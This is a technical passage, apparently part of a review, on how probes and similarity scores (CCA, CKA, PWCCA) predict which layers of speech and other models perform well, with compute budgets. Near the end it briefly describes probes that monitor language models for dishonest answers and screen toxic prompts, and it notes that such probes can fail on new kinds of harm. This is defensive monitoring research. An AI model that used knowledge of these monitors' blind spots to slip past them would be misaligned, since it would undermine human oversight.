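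The correlation of 0.90 is also based on 12 layers whose scores change gradually from one to the next, so they amount to far fewer than 12 independent observations. If word similarity and task performance both rise to a peak in the upper-middle layers and then fall, they will correlate strongly even if they have little else in common. In that case, always using the layer two-thirds of the way up might work almost as well as choosing a layer by its similarity score. The score is more clearly useful when the peak is at different layers in different models, as it is in wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT.

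### What later work with the same measure found

Pasad's 2025 thesis, *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?*, repeated the comparison with a third model, data2vec, and tested several scores against each other. PWCCA and linear probes tracked task performance better than did CKA or a mutual-information score, which clusters the activations and measures how well the clusters match the labels.

CKA often ranked the layers in roughly the right order, but its values gave no obvious threshold for a good layer. They never rose above 0.4 for phones or words, and layers that performed equally well on a task could have quite different scores.

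Phone similarity was a less reliable predictor than in 2022, mainly because of data2vec. In wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, phone recognition was better with layers that were more similar to the phone labels, but in data2vec this relation was weak. The thesis suggests that data2vec may spread information about a phone over neighbouring frames. The similarity score uses an average over the middle third of each phone, so it would miss some of that information.

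In 2022, Pasad and colleagues linked the position of the peak to each model's training objective. *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0* tested this by training HuBERT with an objective like that of wav2vec 2.0. The change had little effect, but the number of training rounds did matter. Each round after the first uses targets derived from the previous round's model. Word similarity peaked at about 0.60 in layers 6 and 7 after one round, and at about 0.66 in layer 9 after two. The paper suggests that the last layers of later-round models may be better for speech recognition, but it didn't test this by training recognisers.

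The advice to avoid the last layers doesn't hold for every model either. *An Exploration of Mamba for Speech Self-Supervised Models* (2025) used CCA to measure similarity to phone labels in models that include Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. In all of them, similarity rose with depth and peaked at or near the last layer. In the audio model of *Listening Forward* (2026), by contrast, linear-probe performance peaked in the middle of the network and fell by 3 to 5 percentage points by the end. Computing the score again for each model is therefore safer than reusing a layer number from a paper.

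A good score doesn't guarantee that a task model will train successfully. The clearest examples are layers 22 and 24 of the large wav2vec 2.0, mentioned earlier. The thesis leaves them out of its main plot to make the trend easier to see, but they are the layers where relying on the score would cause problems.

### When the speech model is trained too

These results are for frozen models. A researcher who fine-tunes the speech model needs to know which layers are worth keeping or changing, and similarity scores have predicted this with mixed success.

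In one successful case, CCA showed that the top layers of wav2vec 2.0, already known to contain little phone and word information, changed the most during fine-tuning for speech recognition. This suggested that their pre-trained weights were a poor starting point, so Pasad and colleagues replaced the weights of the top one to three layers with random values before fine-tuning. The word error rate fell from 49.0% to 44.1% with 10 minutes of transcribed speech, but only from 11.3% to 10.9% with 10 hours.

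The method worked less well for deciding where to add LoRA modules, which are small sets of trainable weights attached to a frozen model. After training HuBERT with modules on all 12 layers, the thesis compared each layer with its original state. Similarity stayed above 0.9 up to layer 9 and then dropped sharply, which suggested that only the top three layers needed modules. But on a dialogue utterance classification task, the best arrangement of four modules used layers 1, 7, 11 and 12 and scored 75.7, compared with 75.5 for modules on every layer.

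The thesis used the same development data to test all 495 ways of placing four modules on 12 layers, so which arrangement scored highest may be partly due to chance. However, the best arrangements for a second task also included low layers, which the similarity scores did not predict.

### Which model to use

Models are harder to compare by linear probe accuracy than by PWCCA because accuracy can't go above 100%. Across the six models in the thesis (small and large versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and data2vec), many layers had similarly high probe accuracy but different task performance. PWCCA scores were spread more evenly and rose more steadily with performance. This fits the earlier calculation for two classes, in which a correlation of 0.9 already corresponds to 98% accuracy. A probe's cross-entropy or code length might separate these layers better than its accuracy does, but the thesis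 tested neither.

The strongest recent result in favour of probes comes from medical imaging. *When Do Cheap Probes Predict Expensive Training?* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a probe could pick the best image encoder for a system that reads three-dimensional CT scans. The encoder turns a scan into a list of vectors, which a language model uses to write a report or answer questions. The paper compared nine variants built from six encoders.

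For each variant, they trained a small probe to predict measurements such as organ size and tissue density, or which diseases were present. They then trained a language model on the same vectors and compared the two rankings. These are the rank correlations for Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest of the four language models:

| What the probe predicts | How they scored the language model | Rank correlation |
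|---|---|---|
| Size | Questions about size | 0.93 |
| Density | Questions about density | 0.93 |
| Texture | Questions about texture | 0.93 |
| Location | Questions about location | 0.97 |
| Disease | Accuracy of the diseases named in its reports | 0.90 |
| Disease | Overall report quality, judged by another language model | 0.97 |

Choosing the variant with the best probe score gave 95 to 100% of the best available result. That range slightly overstates the probe's usefulness because a language model gets some answers right without using the scan. For location, the chosen variant scored 0.68 and the best one 0.72, but a model given another patient's scan still scored 0.33. The chosen variant's gain over that baseline was about 90% of the best variant's gain.

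### How far the CT result extends

By a standard approximation, a rank correlation of 0.90 from nine independent points has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.57 to 0.98. These points aren't fully independent, because three of the encoders appear twice and one of the others combines two encoders in the set. Counting each encoder once would leave six points, and the same correlation would then have an interval of about 0.30 to 0.99. Liang and colleagues ruled out chance with a permutation test, but nine points are too few to tell whether the true correlation is nearly perfect or only moderate.

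The probe rankings for disease, density and texture were almost identical, with correlations above 0.98, so the rows of the table aren't independent confirmations. The table supports one finding about general encoder quality, with size closely related to it, and a separate one about location.

The task is also easier to predict because the probe matches the test closely. The heart-size probe predicts the measurement that determines the correct answer to the heart-size question. Speech researchers rarely have such a close match, because a recogniser also has to handle word boundaries, spelling and unfamiliar words. The judged quality of whole reports is a fairer comparison, and there the correlation varied by language model, from 0.90 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.77 for MedGemma-27B and 0.50 for Gemma-3-27B. The correlation for Gemma-3-27B had been 0.20 before the researchers instructed the model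 to leave out the conversational remarks it tended to add to its reports.

For location, the correlation between the probe's score and the language model's results depended heavily on the probe's design. It was near zero for probes that ignored the order of the vectors and 0.96 for a probe that kept track of position. For the other properties, the correlation was at least 0.57 with all 13 designs tested. The same problem could arise in speech, because a speech recogniser can use the order of the sounds in a word, and averaging the activations over the word removes most of that information.

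Liang and colleagues also tried four variants on a second collection of scans, where some language models hardly learned to answer location questions. One variant had a good probe score, 0.73, but with Llama it scored only 0.34 on these questions, the same as with the wrong patient's scan. With MedGemma it scored 0.78. As with layers 22 and 24 of wav2vec 2.0, the information was available, but training with Llama failed to use it.

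### Rankings that change with the training method

In the CT study, the encoder stayed frozen while training adjusted the language model and its connection to the encoder, so the probe and the language model used the same activations. Downstream performance is harder to predict from a probe when training also changes the encoder. Liang and colleagues cite Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2019), who found that probe accuracy correlated with performance after fine-tuning in image models. They also cite Ericsson, Gouk and Hospedales (2021), who found a weaker relation for models trained without labels and for tasks unlike the training data. The speech models here all learn without labels, so their probe scores may also be a weaker guide to performance after fine-tuning.

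A probe can still help predict the outcome of fine-tuning. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) studied facts in language models, grouped into relations such as a country and its capital. It derived new relations from ones a model already knew and fine-tuned the model on them. The model generalised better when a linear probe could read the original relation's answers before fine-tuning. The probe's success in reading these answers was a better predictor than the model's ability to recall them. When a fine-tuned model was wrong, its answers tended to follow the probe's, which suggests that fine-tuning builds on the structure that the probe detects.

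Even when the speech models are frozen, their ranking depends on the task model. *Speech Self-Supervised Representation Benchmarking* (Zaiem, Kemiche and colleagues, 2023) ranked nine speech models on seven tasks, then repeated the ranking with a different task model. It followed SUPERB, a widely used benchmark that freezes the speech model and learns a weight for each layer. The table gives the correlation between the two rankings and the average result for each task model.

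| Task | Rank correlation | Average with first task model | Average with second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, audiobooks | 0.97 | 5.8% errors | 6.5% errors |
| Speaker verification | 0.75 | 5.2% errors | 2.8% errors |
| Scenario of a spoken command | 0.66 | 62.1% correct | 79.0% correct |
| Speech recognition, Welsh | 0.62 | 50.6% errors | 74.5% errors |
| Speech recognition, conversation | 0.56 | 34.2% errors | 32.4% errors |
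| Emotion recognition | 0.34 | 67.7% correct | 73.0% correct |
| Speech recognition, Basque | 0.15 | 44.7% errors | 69.5% errors |

The Basque result is less worrying than it looks because the second task model was a small network that processed each frame separately and got most words wrong. Nobody would choose a speech model based on that network's results. The emotion result is more worrying because the second task model was better on average. HuBERT Base moved from fourth place to first, while the large wav2vec 2.0 fell from third to last. In conversational speech recognition, WavLM Large rose from fourth to first. With only nine models, these correlations are imprecise, but changes of this size affect which model someone would pick.

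Zaiem and colleagues also warn that evaluating with simple task models may favour unnecessarily large speech models, because a simple task model leaves more of the processing to the speech model. A follow-up, *Speech Self-Supervised Representations Benchmarking* (2023), argues for larger task models.

*GSLM2* (2026) compared speech models on DiscoPhon, a set of tests that don't require training a new classifier, and on SUPERB, which does. The rankings reversed, most clearly for phone recognition. On SUPERB, DinoSR had the lowest phone error rate at 3.66%, ahead of SpidR 2.0 at 4.34% and SpidR at 5.17%. The paper suggests that phones can be easy to read from a model's own pre-trained output while its features are less flexible for a new classifier. A score can therefore predict which speech model is best only for a particular way of using the model.

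### Whether two models will behave alike

For similarity scores between models, the natural test is whether models with similar representations also behave similarly. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, designed a procedure for this:

1. Collect representations that differ in some respect, such as layer or training seed.
2. Choose the most accurate one as the reference.
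3. For each of the others, compute its distance from the reference and the difference in accuracy.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the distances and the accuracy differences.

They applied it to BERT, with these results:

| What differs | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and pre-training seed | Probe: does a sentence answer a question? | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
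| Layer and pre-training seed | Probe: is a film review positive? | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Number of weak directions deleted, and seed | Probe: is a film review positive? | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentences where shared words are misleading | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning seeds | Sentences with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

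The accuracy in the top three rows is that of a linear probe, so these rows compare one indirect measure with another. In the first two rows, layer depth probably also accounts for much of the correlation. Layers that are far apart tend to differ in both activations and probe accuracy, so even a measure that only detected depth could show a strong correlation.

The bottom three rows are closer to the practical question because they compare the same layer in models trained with different seeds, using accuracy on sentences unlike those used in fine-tuning. The measures moderately predicted accuracy on sentences with misleading shared words, which ranged from zero to nearly 60%. They barely predicted accuracy on antonyms and numbers. In image classifiers, their correlation with accuracy on corrupted images was about 0.05.

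Ding and colleagues also explain why no measure did best on every test. They deleted BERT's directions of variation, starting with the weakest, until the measured change exceeded the usual difference between two training seeds. In the last layer, CKA reached that threshold only after 97% of the directions were gone, by which point a sentiment probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). PWCCA reached it after about 55%, when the probe's accuracy was still 75%. But PWCCA is also very sensitive to the seed. By its measure, layer 7 differed more between two separately trained models than it did from any other layer of the same model.

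### A broader benchmark

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) extended this kind of test to 24 similarity measures, using graph, language and image models. Two of its six tests concern behaviour: among models trained with different seeds but otherwise identical, they check whether less similar representations go with larger differences in accuracy, or in the probabilities the models assigned to each answer. The table gives the rank correlations for one model of each kind, with accuracy first and probabilities second.

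| Measure | Graph model | BERT | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.27 / 0.58 | −0.06 / 0.48 | 0.36 / 0.30 |
| Procrustes | 0.28 / 0.63 | −0.14 / 0.40 | 0.21 / 0.24 |
| RSA | 0.32 / 0.63 | −0.23 / 0.44 | 0.06 / 0.12 |
| Overlap of nearest neighbours | 0.28 / 0.42 | 0.17 / 0.54 | −0.11 / 0.36 |
| SVCCA | 0.01 / 0.23 | −0.08 / 0.47 | 0.29 / 0.21 |
| PWCCA | −0.05 / 0.38 | −0.33 / −0.32 | −0.02 / 0.13 |
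| GULP without a penalty | −0.27 / 0.38 | −0.36 / −0.30 | 0.02 / 0.07 |

Most of the measures predict differences in individual answers better than differences in accuracy. Two models can both be 90% accurate but make their mistakes on different inputs, so comparing their answers to each input is a better way to tell whether one could replace the other than comparing their overall accuracy.

The negative results for PWCCA and GULP on BERT may be due to the small sample. The film-review validation set has only 872 sentences for BERT's 768 neurons per layer, so forced overlap makes at least 87% of the canonical correlations exactly 1 if the columns are independent. GULP without a penalty has the same problem. We therefore can't infer much from these results about how either measure would do with more sentences or a suitable penalty.

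No measure was best in all three areas. Averaged over all six tests, CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and eleventh for graph models. The overlap of nearest neighbours did best for image models, and Procrustes was in the top half in all three areas. Small choices in how a measure is computed also mattered. For example, when the task was to separate BERT models trained on labels with different amounts of randomness, Procrustes scored 0.49 if the representations were first rescaled to the same size and 0.86 if they were not, where 1 is perfect.

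In another test, which is relevant to behaviour on new data, Klabunde and colleagues planted clues that gave away the answer in the training data and checked whether a similarity measure could be used to identify the models that relied on them. CKA did this perfectly for the graph model and the image classifier. For BERT it scored 0.38, and the best of the 24 measures scored 0.64. A high similarity score is therefore weak evidence that two language models will fail in the same situations.

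These findings need not conflict with Pasad's recommendation of PWCCA, because the two kinds of study use it differently. The speech studies compare activations with phone or word labels, which makes PWCCA similar to a linear probe. The other two studies compare one network with another, so the score also reflects differences unrelated to the task. ReSi includes no speech models and takes nearly all its representations from the last hidden layer, so it gives little guidance on comparing the middle layers of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT.

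### Testing a score on a new task

Because the evidence varies so much between tasks and models, it is worth checking a score before relying on it. The check requires training several task models. For a 12-layer speech model, that may be nearly half the work of trying every layer, so it makes most sense for someone who will use the score repeatedly, for example on larger models or other languages. The steps are:

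1. Choose the task model, the error measure and whether the speech model will stay frozen. A different choice may require a new check.
2. Compute the score for every layer and record the ranking before training any task models.
3. Train the task model on at least five or six layers from across the range of scores, including some that should do badly. Repeat a few of the runs with different seeds to see how much the results vary by chance.
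4. Compute the rank correlation between the score and task performance, with a confidence interval.
5. Compare the correlation with a shuffled baseline and with a simple rule based on depth.
6. Compare the layer that the score ranks first with the best layer found.

If there are no ties and d_i is the difference between layer i's two ranks, the rank correlation over n layers is:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

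Suppose a phone probe ranks six layers of wav2vec 2.0 in the order 8, 7, 9, 5, 11, 2, and a speech recogniser's results rank them 7, 8, 9, 5, 2, 11. Four layers are out of place by one rank, so the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/210, or 0.89. An approximate 95% interval is:

$$\tanh\left( \operatorname{artanh}(\rho) \pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{1.06}{n-3}} \right)$$

Here the interval is 0.23 to 0.99, so the score probably has some predictive value but may predict performance only weakly. The approximation is rough with so few layers. For a correlation of 0.9, the interval narrows to 0.66 to 0.97 with 12 independent points and 0.77 to 0.96 with 24.

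For the shuffled baseline, the researcher reorders the task results. Six layers have only 720 possible orders, so a program can try them all. Twelve of these give a correlation of at least 0.89, so a correlation that high would occur by chance 1.7% of the time. With four layers, even a perfect match would occur by chance one time in 24.

The shuffled baseline is too lenient for layers of one model because shuffling destroys the gradual change from one layer to the next, so it helps to also test a rule based on depth, such as ranking layers by how close they are to layer 8. If that rule predicts performance just as well, the probe adds nothing beyond depth. Repeating the whole check with a probe for an unrelated property, such as the speaker's identity, also helps. If the layers come from several models, the researcher should compute the interval by resampling whole models, since layers of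 the same model aren't independent.

When a score is used to choose a layer, the most important check is how close the top-ranked layer's performance is to the best layer's. Correlation doesn't measure this directly. A score with a modest correlation can misorder the poor layers but still pick one almost as good as the best, while a score with a high correlation can put a layer that fails to train at the top. If the top-ranked layer has a word error rate of 10.2%, the best has 10.0%, and repeated runs vary by 0.3 points, the difference is too small to justify searching further. If the gap is several times larger than that variation, the researcher should train the task model on the remaining layers instead of relying on the score.

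## What each method costs

A layer analysis involves running the model to collect activations, labelling the data, fitting the probe or computing the score, and running the controls needed to interpret the result. Both probes and subspace comparisons require running the model, and both require labels when they test for the same property. Fitting a linear probe to saved activations takes about as much compute as CCA, although papers often describe CCA as the less demanding method. CCA does take less compute than training a speech recogniser on every layer.

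### Collecting the activations

A frozen model only has to process the recordings once, because a single pass produces the activations of every layer. The large wav2vec 2.0 has 24 transformer layers with 1,024 neurons each and about 300 million weights in total. Each weight takes part in one multiplication per frame, so an hour of speech requires at least 54 trillion multiplications. Saving that hour's activations from all 24 layers at 16 bits per number takes about 9 gigabytes. Rahul and colleagues worked with about four hours of speech, but their model has 49 representations of 3,840 numbers per frame, so saving them all takes 134 gigabytes.

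Saving the activations makes later analysis much faster. *BAT* (2026), a paper about an audio transformer, timed a linear probe on saved activations at 0.09 milliseconds per pass, compared with 10.3 milliseconds for a probing method that runs the full model each time.

Collecting activations can take longer than training probes on them. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) reports about 300 hours of feature extraction on machines with three GPUs each, and about 60 hours in total for training its linguistic probes. Although ridge regression has a closed-form solution, the paper's ridge regressions took about 1,000 hours on 128-core machines, presumably because brain recordings contain so many separate signals to predict.

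### The arithmetic of one fit

The table gives the order of computation for n inputs, layers of width d (or d₁ and d₂), c classes and T passes through the training data.

| Calculation | Computation | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|
| CCA | n(d₁² + d₂²) + d₁³ + d₂³ | d₁² + d₂² |
| Linear CKA from products between neurons | n(d₁² + d₂² + d₁d₂) | d₁² + d₂² |
| Linear CKA from products between inputs | n²(d₁ + d₂) | n² |
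| Linear probe, closed form | nd² + ndc + d³ | d² |
| Linear probe, gradient descent | Tndc | dc |

*Finding Linear Structure in Large Datasets with Scalable Canonical Correlation Analysis* (Ma, Lu and Foster, 2015) gives the figures for CCA. The terms with n come from computing the covariance matrices, and the cubed terms come from computing their inverse square roots. When the second matrix holds 39 phone labels, d₂ is so small that its terms add little, which leaves nd² + d³, the same as for a closed-form probe.

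Linear CKA needs no matrix factorisation, as Kornblith and colleagues point out. Its two forms give the same score, and for a single comparison the one based on neurons takes less computation when there are many more inputs than neurons. The form based on inputs can take less when comparing many layers, because the program builds each layer's table of inner products once and then needs only n² multiplications per pair of layers. With 7,000 segments, comparing all pairs of 24 layers takes about 1.2 trillion multiplications this way, compared with 2.2 trillion for the form based on neurons. The tables occupy about 5 gigabytes. For an hour of single frames they are too large, so only the form based on neurons is practical.

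When there are many training examples, fitting a probe by gradient descent takes roughly 2Tc/d times as many multiplications as using the closed-form solution, where T is the number of full passes through the data, c is the number of classes (1 for a yes-or-no property) and d is the number of neurons. Rahul and colleagues used 1,000 passes, 57 phone classes and 3,840 neurons, so gradient descent takes about 30 times as many multiplications. For a yes-or-no property with 100 passes and 1,024 neurons, it would take about a fifth as many.

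The closed form minimises squared error instead of cross-entropy. According to *Linear Models*, in the guide to the Python library scikit-learn, the two can give similar accuracy in practice, and the closed form can be significantly faster with many classes. MLP probes have no closed form. *Beyond task performance* (2026), which probes animal-sound models, fits a ridge regression and trains an MLP with 256 hidden units for up to 100 passes. On 5,600 training examples with 1,024 neurons, that MLP would need about 40 times as much arithmetic as the regression.

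Klabunde and colleagues recorded how long each similarity measure took in their ReSi benchmark. On BERT, the average comparison took 0.11 seconds with CKA, 0.8 with Procrustes, 3.9 with PWCCA and 8.5 with RSA. One measure based on topology took almost five minutes. These times come from different machines and datasets, so they are only a rough guide. On a large image classifier, CKA was slower than Procrustes, averaging 110 seconds to Procrustes's 5.5.

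### A budget for a 24-layer model

Suppose a researcher wants to run three analyses on the large wav2vec 2.0:

- Linear probes for five properties, with five penalties and three random seeds, require 24 × 5 × 5 × 3 = 1,800 fits.
- CCA with three properties and nine data splits requires 24 × 3 × 9 = 648 closed-form solutions.
- CKA between every pair of layers requires 24 × 23 / 2 = 276 scores.

The next table estimates the arithmetic for 7,000 segments, 5,600 of them for training, and at most 39 classes per property. It counts a matrix factorisation as d³ multiplications, which is somewhat low.

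| Step | Number | Multiplications (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model on an hour of speech | 1 pass | 54 |
| Probes, 100 passes of gradient descent each | 1,800 fits | 80 |
| Probes in closed form, each from scratch | 1,800 fits | 13 |
| Probes in closed form, with shared factorisations | 72 factorisations | 0.7 |
| CCA with labels | 648 solutions | 5 |
| CKA between layers | 276 scores | 2 |

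A processor that performs 100 billion multiplications a second would take about nine minutes to run the model, 13 minutes to train the probes by gradient descent, and one minute to compute CCA.

The number of fits is a poor measure of compute because many closed-form fits can share the step that takes the most computation. If the five properties label the same segments, their probes all use the same covariance matrix of activations. One factorisation of that matrix also works for all five penalties, and scikit-learn's *RidgeCV* can efficiently test several penalties at once. With the closed form, a random seed matters only if it changes the training examples. That leaves one factorisation per layer and seed, or 72 in total.

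The probe total of 1,800 includes the search for a good penalty, but the CCA total of 648 doesn't. CCA has two penalties, so trying five values of each would require 25 solutions per split, or 16,200 in all, although these could share factorisations too.

### Cheaper than a recogniser, but not than a probe

Pasad and colleagues argued in 2022 that CCA is much less demanding than evaluating every layer on a task, because it needs fewer samples and has a closed-form solution. To limit computation in their own experiments, they trained task models on only every other layer of the large speech models.

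CCA can take far less computation than training a recogniser on each layer. Training a recogniser with 40 million weights for ten passes over 100 hours of speech takes about 22,000 trillion multiplications, counting three per weight and frame to cover both prediction and learning. Training one for each of 24 layers takes over 500,000 trillion, about 100,000 times as many as the 648 CCA solutions. The saved activations for the 100 hours would also fill almost 900 gigabytes.

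This advantage nearly disappears when CCA is compared with a linear probe. For one layer, one property and one split, both methods compute the covariance matrix of the activations, factorise it and multiply the activations by the labels. CCA then performs one more small factorisation. The probe can use the same 7,000 segments, so it doesn't need more data either.

Pasad and colleagues used the same phone and word CCA scores to predict several tasks, and they also call their method more scalable than task-specific probing because it is task-agnostic. But a phone probe's accuracy is just as reusable, and both methods need new labels for a new property. Either method can replace most of the compute-heavy training runs if its score predicts the task well, as it did for most of the speech tasks and in the CT study.

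### How many labels a probe needs

Comparing layers requires no labels, and avoiding labelling often matters more than saving computing time. A forced aligner can produce thousands of phone and word labels from an hour of transcribed speech, but for other properties someone may have to find the examples by hand.

In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) studied probes for properties with very few positive examples but plenty of negative ones, motivated by the need to monitor AI systems for rare misbehaviour. They probed Gemma-2-9b for spam emails and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for dishonest answers. They compared balanced training sets with sets that added all the available negatives, 1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty.

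With one to ten positive examples, the extra negatives raised the average AUROC of the five best kinds of probe by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. Recall, measured here as the share of positives that a probe catches while wrongly flagging 1% of negatives, rose by 0.093 for spam and 0.034 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the AUROC gains almost disappeared.

The language model GPT-4o mini also wrote spam emails based on the real ones. Using these to double the number of positives raised the AUROC of the five best probes by 0.026 and recall by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Averaged over all 13 kinds of probe, tripling worked best. Performance fell at ten or twenty times the original number, possibly because the probes learned the style of the generated emails. Probes on larger models tended to need fewer positives, but the trend wasn't perfectly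 consistent.

These results are encouraging, but they don't show that a handful of labels is enough for a layer analysis:

- The benefit of extra negatives didn't clearly carry over to new data. On spam text messages, with one to ten positives, AUROC rose by 0.012 but recall fell by 0.031.
- Tyagi and Heimersheim picked the five best probes by their test results, which someone with only three positive examples couldn't do.
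- Spam is an easy concept for a language model, and the researchers kept only examples where the model itself knew the right answer.
- They probed one layer per model. For Gemma, earlier research had already identified the best layer, so the study doesn't count the labels needed to find it.

The last limitation matters most for the running example. A few recordings of a rare speech sound may be enough to train a usable probe on a known layer, and it makes sense to keep all other sounds as negative examples. Ranking 24 layers is harder because neighbouring layers' scores may differ by less than the error in each score.

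### The cost of making a score readable

Controls for a probe mostly repeat steps that take little compute. Training on shuffled labels doubles the number of fits. Rahul and colleagues fitted 4,900 probes, covering 49 representations, ten probe settings, five folds and two sets of labels, and ran everything on one GPU. An untrained copy of the model requires another pass over the recordings and another round of fits. The online code trains the probe repeatedly, but if each batch doubles the number of labels sent so far, the training sets together are only about as large as the full one.

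Shuffling can take longer for similarity scores than for probes because there are often more scores to recompute. With 200 shuffles, the 276 comparisons between layers become 55,200. At the speeds measured on BERT, these would take less than two hours with CKA, 60 hours with PWCCA and 130 hours with RSA. A program can be much faster if it reuses each layer's covariance matrix, which doesn't change when the layer's rows are shuffled.

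A second training run to serve as a ceiling is by far the largest hidden use of compute. The large wav2vec 2.0 was trained on 60,000 hours of speech. If training takes three times the arithmetic of running the model, one training pass through that data takes about 180,000 times as much computation as collecting activations from one hour.

Studies of similarity measures therefore often use small models or existing ones. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten small image networks for their layer-matching test. ReSi needed ten models per dataset for its two tests of behaviour and at least two groups of five for several others. For BERT, Klabunde and colleagues avoided pre-training by fine-tuning 25 versions that other researchers had pre-trained from different seeds.

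Measuring similarity to a reference model may also depend on labels, as it did when Saphra and Lopez used taggers as references. Comparing wav2vec 2.0 with a "good phone layer" in HuBERT depends on them too, because someone had to use phone labels to find that layer.

CCA doesn't need a second training run or a reference model when the second matrix contains phone labels. Interpreting the result therefore takes much less work than interpreting a comparison between models, and about as much as interpreting a probe.

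### Using a probe in a running model

The choice of layer affects how much computation a system needs after the analysis. Pasad and colleagues note that a system using an intermediate layer can discard the layers above it. Using layer 12 of a 24-layer speech model halves the transformer's computation for every recording.

A probe can also be part of a working system. Companies that run language models often use a separate "guard" model to screen users' prompts for harmful content. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (Meyoyan and Del Corro, 2026) instead trains probes on the activations that the main model computes anyway. These probes combine information from all tokens and layers through simple pooling, a small set of learned weights, or attention layers with 35 million parameters.

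They measured how long it took to process a prompt and produce one token with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and how accurately toxic prompts were detected. F1 combines the share of toxic prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that are toxic.

| Setup | Time per prompt (ms) | Peak memory (GB) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model alone | 26 | 6.5 | – |
| With pooling probe | 30 | 6.5 | 73.5 |
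| With learned-weights probe | 31 | 6.7 | 80.5 |
| With attention probe | 40 | 7.0 | 84.5 |
| With a separate guard model, ToxicChat-T5 | 88 | 8.0 | 82.2 |
| With a separate guard model, Llama Guard 3 | 123 | 22.8 | – |

The attention probe beat ToxicChat-T5 and added 14 milliseconds, compared with 62 for ToxicChat-T5. The test exaggerates the relative slowdown from every kind of screening, because a normal answer has many tokens and the prompt needs screening only once. The probes also take little compute to tune. Meyoyan and Del Corro tried about 100 configurations per dataset, which they say would be prohibitive with guard models of several billion parameters.

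Training the probes on a different safety dataset lowered their F1 on the same toxic prompts from 84.5% to 72.9% for the attention probe and from 80.5% to 64.8% for the one with learned weights. Meyoyan and Del Corro warn that probes can fail silently on new kinds of harm and that some systems may still need a guard model, so upkeep should include fresh labels and regular retraining. Similarity scores describe a whole set of inputs, so they can't classify individual prompts as probes do.
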